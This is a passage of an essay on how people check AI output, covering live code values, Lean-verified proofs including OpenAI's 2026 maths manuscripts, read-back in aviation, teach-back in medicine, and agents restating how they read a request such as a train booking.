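All three successful formats used colours, yet colours lowered error detection in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because Zhou and colleagues made people name the faulty step, so they had to examine the steps before rejecting a solution. Another possible reason is that people who kept finding errors learned to expect them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned agent log, which also used highlights and links, raised confidence but not detection, so tidier presentation does not reliably help people catch errors.

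The participants were university students checking school maths, so they could also have solved these problems themselves. Someone who doesn't understand unit conversion would still have trouble spotting a wrong conversion in a graph.

### Running a program is different from drawing one

When a model converts its prose into a graph, it copies its mistakes. In one problem from Nguyen and colleagues, about how long fog takes to cover a city, the model wrote that 17 × 241 is 4,100. A graph of that solution would have arrows leading from 17 and 241 to 4,100. This might make the multiplication easier to find, but the reader would still have to do it. If a computer did the multiplication and printed 4,097, the reader could see the error without doing any arithmetic.

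The printed result gives her new evidence because the computer calculates it from scratch and is very unlikely to repeat the model's mistake. The program form in Zhou and colleagues' study looked like running code but lacked this advantage, because it replayed the steps of the same solution, including the planted error.

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tested what happens when people can see real results as they read code. Eight participants used an editor that ran AI-written Python code continuously and displayed the values each line produced. Nine others used the same editor without the live values, but could run the code and print any values they wanted. Everyone did two tasks, each with five suggested programs written by AI models of the time.

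One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions was right. Three people without live values accepted a program that handled ties wrongly. One never ran the code. The other two ran one suggestion on the supplied string, which contained a tie. But they saw only the final answer, which didn't show that another pair was equally common. With live values, a reader could see the count for every pair and notice the tie.

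One of the three people also relied on a comment that incorrectly described the code below it as resolving ties alphabetically. A comment describes what the code should do, so it can be wrong when the code is wrong, while a displayed value shows what the code did.

In the other task, which used a table of data about dogs, three people without live values ran out of time before they finished checking. One of them had to keep editing and rerunning each suggestion, and lost track of which ones looked promising. Everyone with live values checked the suggestions successfully in both tasks. In the second task, they spent 14% of their time reading the list of suggestions, compared with 30% for people without live values (p = 0.02).

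The pattern fits the idea that people use checks more when they take less effort, but the difference between three failures out of nine and none out of eight could easily be due to chance (p = 0.206 for each task). The study is also too small to show how live values affect false alarms.

Running a program tests only the inputs someone tries. A string without a tie would not have revealed the fault, even with every value displayed. Some people also produce evidence of a defect but fail to recognise it, as Dissanayake and colleagues saw.

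Running the program also doesn't check whether it solves the right problem. A program for Arash's festival that left out the youth club's money would run without errors and print 330.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A machine-checked proof goes further than a test because it can cover every possible case. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from accepted rules and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't, however convincing the argument sounds in English.

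In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten longstanding problems. Quartz (2026) reported that they came with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs that contained no "sorry", the word that stands in for a missing step. A mathematician who had only the manuscript would have to follow about 25 pages of argument per result. With the Lean proofs, she can let the computer check the steps and concentrate on ten formal statements and the definitions they use. She should also look at the axioms the proofs assume, which Lean can list, because someone can avoid writing "sorry" by declaring the missing step an axiom.

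The release also included an account in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Such an account may help people understand the idea behind a proof, but it is no further evidence that the theorem is true.

On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. A company representative said OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites the news site Retraction Watch.

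Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. A sign error is easy to miss in a long argument, and a clearer prose version would probably have repeated the error. Lean would have rejected any step that was valid only with the wrong sign.

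Computers, not readers, do most of the extra work of producing a formal version. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's claim that its model took about 88 hours to find a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify it. If a mathematician would otherwise need weeks to check the steps, the formal version easily satisfies the payoff rule.

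### What the reader still has to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose a model tries to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The intended statement is that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. If the formal version leaves out "larger than n", it requires only that a prime exists, so Lean will accept a valid but trivial proof that uses 2 for every n.

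Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. In one maths question from Nguyen and colleagues' paper, the task is to find the largest value of an expression in which a, b, c and d are positive, but b, c and d are also set to zero. No numbers can meet both conditions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 0 and also a proof that it is 1,000.

These mistakes are often easier to find than a flaw in a long proof because the statement is much shorter. But the reader has to know both the subject and Lean's notation. A formal definition can differ from the usual one in a detail that matters only in unusual cases, and the reader also has to check every definition it depends on.

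The prose paper helps because a mathematician can compare its claims with the formal statement. If the paper claims a result for all fluids and the Lean version covers only one kind, the computer has checked less than the paper claims. However, if the same model wrote both, both may contain the same misreading of the original problem, so she should also compare the formal statement with the problem's original wording.

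Lean cannot check whether a correct theorem is original or important. Mint reports that mathematicians have also questioned whether AI-generated proofs are clear enough for others to understand and build on. A researcher who wants to use a proof's method elsewhere needs an explanation of why it works, even if she is sure it does.

Few everyday answers can take this form because Lean, like probabilistically checkable proofs, needs a claim precise enough for a mechanical test. A company could prove that a payroll program never pays anyone a negative amount, but not that a summary of a meeting is fair. Even with the payroll proof, someone would have to notice that a program that pays everyone nothing also meets the requirement.

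## Can restatement expose a misunderstanding?

Suppose on Wednesday 7 October a traveller asks an AI agent to book her a train to Paris "next Friday". She means 16 October, but the agent books for 9 October. If the agent had first written "I'm about to book Friday 9 October", she could have stopped it. A proof that it had found the cheapest ticket for the 9th would not have revealed the mistake, and neither would a second agent that read her message the same way.

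The same phrase can also mislead her. If the agent writes "The cheapest fare is next Friday", meaning the 16th, she may tell her friend in Paris to expect her on the 9th.

### Who should restate the message?

Either side can restate a message, and either in the same words or in new ones.

| | The agent misreads her request | She misreads the agent's message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender repeats the words | She writes "next Friday" again | The agent writes "next Friday" again |
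| Sender rewords | She writes "Friday 16 October" | The agent writes "Friday 16 October" |
| Receiver repeats the words | The agent writes "Booking next Friday" | She replies "Great, next Friday" |
| Receiver rewords | The agent writes "Booking Friday 9 October" | She replies "So I arrive on the 9th" |

If two people take "next Friday" to mean different dates, repeating the phrase won't expose the misunderstanding, whoever repeats it. The sender can prevent it by giving the date, but people often don't notice that their own words are ambiguous, because they know what they meant. When the receiver gives the date, the sender learns of the misunderstanding even if neither of them suspected one.

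The agent's restatement helps by showing the traveller how the agent interpreted her request, even though it contains no evidence about trains. She can compare that interpretation with what she meant, which only she knows. If agents pick each of the two Fridays half the time, "Booking now" leaves her with one bit of uncertainty about which Friday the agent chose, and "Friday 9 October" removes it. A restatement adds no information about the day if she already has a ticket with the date printed on it, although it may make the date easier to notice.

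### Read-back in aviation

Pilots routinely restate, or "read back", a controller's radio instructions so that the controller can correct any mistakes. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of recordings from eight US centres that handle aircraft between airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours from Kansas City. The table also includes an earlier study, cited by Cardosi, of approach control, which handles aircraft near airports, and two results cited in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017).

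| Recordings | Instructions read back wrongly | Wrong read-backs left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Between airports, eight centres | 27 of 3,576 (0.8%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Between airports, Kansas City | 9 of 1,169 (0.8%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Approach control, earlier study | Under 1% | About half |
| Control towers | 1% or less | 40% |
| Approach control, later study | 6% | 92% |

Controllers handling flights between airports corrected 31 of 36 errors, or 86%. This is much higher than most of the detection rates for AI errors, but the task is much easier because the controller only has to compare a few numbers with an instruction she has just given. The true rate is uncertain because the other studies found far more uncorrected errors, and the study that reported 92% used a different method from earlier ones.

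In Cardosi's recordings, instructions with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of all instructions but produced 26% of the errors. That implies an error rate of about 5%, compared with 0.6% for shorter instructions. Cardosi suggested that two short messages may work better than one long one, and the same may be true when an agent confirms a complicated booking.

A controller also has to decide which differences matter. Chen and colleagues looked at 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. In one, a controller told a pilot to turn right onto a taxiway, and the pilot's read-back left out the turn. The controller didn't correct it, possibly because turning right was the only sensible way to reach the destination. Software that flagged every such difference would raise many false alarms.

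These recordings can't show how many accidents read-back prevents, because none of the studies compared flights with and without it. A correct read-back also doesn't guarantee a correct action, since a pilot can repeat a radio frequency correctly and then misdial it.

### Teach-back in medicine

A pilot who reads back "125.46" shows that he heard the number, but a patient who repeats "take one tablet twice daily" may still not know whether to take both tablets at breakfast. Many clinicians therefore use teach-back, in which the patient explains the instructions in her own words. The clinician then corrects any misunderstanding and asks the patient to explain again.

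Doctors may not often check whether patients have understood them. For *Closing the Loop* (2003), Schillinger and colleagues recorded doctors' appointments with diabetes patients who had difficulty understanding health information. The doctors checked patients' understanding or recall of only 15 of 124 new concepts.

A randomised trial of a similar method found a small benefit. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), Fink and colleagues had some patients repeat back what they had learned about their operation before consenting to it. These patients scored 71% on a comprehension test, compared with 68% for the others. The benefit may have been larger for the few patients who had misunderstood something important.

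The traveller and the agent communicate in writing, so neither can mishear the other, and the remaining errors are mostly about meaning. Teach-back is therefore a closer model than read-back. To check whether she has misread it, the agent could ask "What day will you tell your friend?" That would be tiresome for every train ticket but might be reasonable before a payment she can't reverse. GitHub, a site that hosts programming projects, already uses a weaker version of this check by making people type a project's name before deleting it. This catches someone who has selected the wrong project, but not someone who thinks she can undo the deletion.

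### When extra words help a listener

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. By that standard, a restatement should contain only the detail its reader needs. However, ILLC's *Too much information?* (2026), an article in a University of Amsterdam student magazine, describes experiments by Rubio-Fernández in which most people said "the blue star" even when there was only one star. They mentioned colour more often when the display contained more objects, and less often when the other objects were blue too.

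Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *When Redundancy Is Useful*, explain such choices with a model in which words are not perfectly reliable. Imagine a big red pin, a big blue pin and a small blue pin. Suppose a size word fits the right object with a strength of 0.8 and a wrong one with 0.2, because people disagree about what counts as small. For colour words, the figures are 0.99 and 0.01. A listener who hears "the small pin" gives the small blue pin a probability of

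0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 67%

"The small blue pin" raises this to 80%, because "blue" almost rules out the red pin. For the big red pin, "the red pin" already gives 98%, and adding "big" raises it only to 99%. On this account, a redundant word helps most when the other words are unreliable.

"Next Friday" is unreliable in this sense, so adding "16 October" helps a great deal. The weekday in "Friday 16 October" is then redundant, but it serves as a check on the date. If the agent typed a random wrong date, it would fall on a Friday only about one time in seven, so checking a calendar would usually reveal the mistake.

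Extra words can also make a description easier to use without making it more precise. Several studies that ILLC cites found that people located an object faster when its description included a redundant word. This may be because a colour word, for example, lets them skip most of a crowded display.

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Over-specified referring expressions impair comprehension* (2011), Engelhardt, Demiral and Ferreira showed people only two objects at a time, and unnecessary adjectives slowed them down. With only two objects, an extra word can save little searching. In *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* (2006), Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira found that people rated over-detailed instructions no worse than concise ones, but their eye movements showed brief confusion.

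A needless word can also suggest a contrast that doesn't exist. If the agent writes "I've booked your outward ticket", the traveller may assume it has booked, or will book, a return ticket too. Writing "your ticket" would make that mistake less likely.

### True explanations that people misread

People also read more into explanations than they contain. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four kinds of explanation, all accurate, for a simple model's predictions about disease. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that could be inferred or ruled out from it and one that couldn't, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

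One explanation was a chart of how much the model relied overall on each measurement, such as glucose or body mass index. It did not show whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk, but many people thought it did. Participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of their eight statements on average, although it was the right answer for four. Those who over-interpreted the overall chart were more confident than those who didn't.

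The paper concludes that the explanations people understood best were also the most misleading, but the evidence for this is mixed. For statements that could be judged from the explanation, accuracy was 85% with a diagram of how two measurements affected the prediction, 68% with the overall chart, 53% with a counterfactual (a change that would reverse the prediction), and 50% with a description of the model's structure. Counterfactuals did lead to fewer over-interpretations than the other kinds of explanation. But the description of the model's structure, which people understood least, wasn't significantly less misleading than the diagram or the chart.

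Repeating a true explanation would not correct these misreadings. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second explanation that addresses the likely misreading of the first. Suppose a system predicts a high risk of heart attack and cites cholesterol as the biggest factor. A patient may conclude that lowering her cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual could show that the prediction would change if she lowered her blood pressure and exercised more. The counterfactual alone might suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the first explanation corrects that impression.

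The proposal treats redundancy as a cost, but not one to remove completely. It measures what a second explanation, Y, adds to the first, X, as

information gain = H(Y) − I(X;Y)

Here H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X;Y) is the amount it shares with X. The overlap should be small, so that the reader learns something new, but not zero, or she may not see how the two explanations fit together. Two explanations could score well on this measure and still not correct the misreading, because the formula doesn't include readers' mistaken beliefs.

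People also misread models' reasoning traces. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted sentences one at a time from two models' reasoning about school maths problems and had the models write the next step again. They showed 80 people a step and four earlier sentences, only one of which changed that step when deleted. People picked the right sentence 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected by chance. On the questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time.

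In one example, the deletion test found that "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" prompted the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters", rather than the earlier sentence that gave the distance. This is partly because the distance was also in the original question, so the model could still use it after the researchers deleted one copy. A deletion test can therefore make repeated information look unimportant even when the model relies on it. The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting what prompts a model's next sentence, but it doesn't show that they fail to follow the model's argument.

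The trial with surgical patients tested a remedy on readers, unlike the two papers by Xuan and colleagues and the work by Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg.

### Agents that state how they read the request

Studies of people using AI agents have found many cases where the agent misread a request. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), one person asked for a spreadsheet and got a survey. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of 31 users, one person asked for help planning a trip and got basic advice that seemed to assume they had never flown or been abroad.

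*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real programming sessions and distinguished failures to follow an explicit instruction from failures to infer what the developer meant. An agent that booked the wrong "next Friday" would have made the second kind of error. The analysis counted a failure only if the developer objected in the conversation, so it leaves out misunderstandings that developers didn't notice or that they fixed without comment, which are the ones a restatement might expose.

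Some new systems show how they interpret a request so that users can correct them. *NeuroSync* (2025) displays the tasks that a model has inferred, so that people with little programming experience can change them without reading code. Its designers first studied six such people using ordinary chatbots, and all six got code that didn't match what they wanted. Users struggled both to express their goals and to understand the code they got back.

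*AssumptionMiner* (2026) has a model list its assumptions as it writes a program, such as the data's format or what should happen after an error. In a set of 180 AI-written programs, every task involved at least two unstated assumptions, and the average was 3.8. Unlike clarifying questions, a list doesn't require the user to answer anything before the model starts.

However, an agent can list an assumption only if it recognises that it has made one. If it never considered that "next Friday" could mean the 16th, it won't list the date as an assumption or ask about it. A plain statement of what it is about to do, "Friday 9 October, one adult, London to Paris", still exposes the misreading. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents should state their assumptions and say when they are uncertain.

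There is little direct evidence on how many misreadings people would catch this way. In the closest test, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed users a display of requirements and assumptions, which raised their confidence but did not help them detect more errors. The display appeared after the agent had finished, and many of the errors were about website facts, on which users had no private knowledge to compare with the agent's account.

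A better test could adapt the procedure in *Is That Clear?* (2026), which compares responses that follow clarifying questions with responses that don't. Participants read a scenario with a list of requirements, then see a prepared response and mark which of its three decisions they want changed. Researchers could plant a misread requirement in half of the responses, add a restatement of the request to randomly chosen ones, and compare detection and false alarm rates with and without the restatement.

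### One wording or many?

The argument for restating an idea in many ways is that readers know different things. An explanation of compound interest that makes sense to a gardener may mean nothing to an accountant. A writer can't tell in advance which version will work, and a reader who has already understood loses only a little time on the rest. This argument doesn't depend on the theory that some people learn best by listening and others by looking, which experiments have mostly failed to support.

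In *Please speak unpredictably*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) argues that speakers should instead cut redundancy until listeners can't predict the meaning of what comes next, because anything they can predict wastes their time. But dkl9 accepts that redundancy protects against misunderstanding, and relaxes the rule for large audiences, whose members vary in how much they can infer. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. A textbook can't respond to its thousands of readers, while a chatbot usually has one reader, who can ask for another explanation if the first one fails.

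Restating a request shows the traveller whether the agent has understood her, which she can't know beforehand. It looks wasteful under dkl9's rule because she can usually predict what the agent will say, but it is predictable only when the agent has understood her. How much uncertainty a restatement removes depends on how often the agent gets the restated detail wrong, and its value also depends on how serious a mistake would be. The table uses invented figures for the train booking.

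| Detail | Chance of a misreading | Uncertainty removed | Cost if wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 9 October | 30% | 0.88 bits | £90 | £27.00 |
| Standard class | 5% | 0.29 bits | £10 | £0.50 |
| One adult | 2% | 0.14 bits | £90 | £1.80 |
| Leaving from London | 0.1% | 0.01 bits | £90 | £0.09 |

If reading each detail costs her the equivalent of 10p and she would notice any mistake, the agent should state the date, the class and the number of passengers, but could leave out London. Ranking the details by uncertainty alone would put the class ahead of the number of passengers, although a mistake about the number of passengers costs her more on average.

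In practice, the agent would have to estimate these chances. If it was sure that "next Friday" meant the 9th, it would put the risk of a misunderstanding near zero and leave out the date. So it is safer for designers to require the date in every confirmation.
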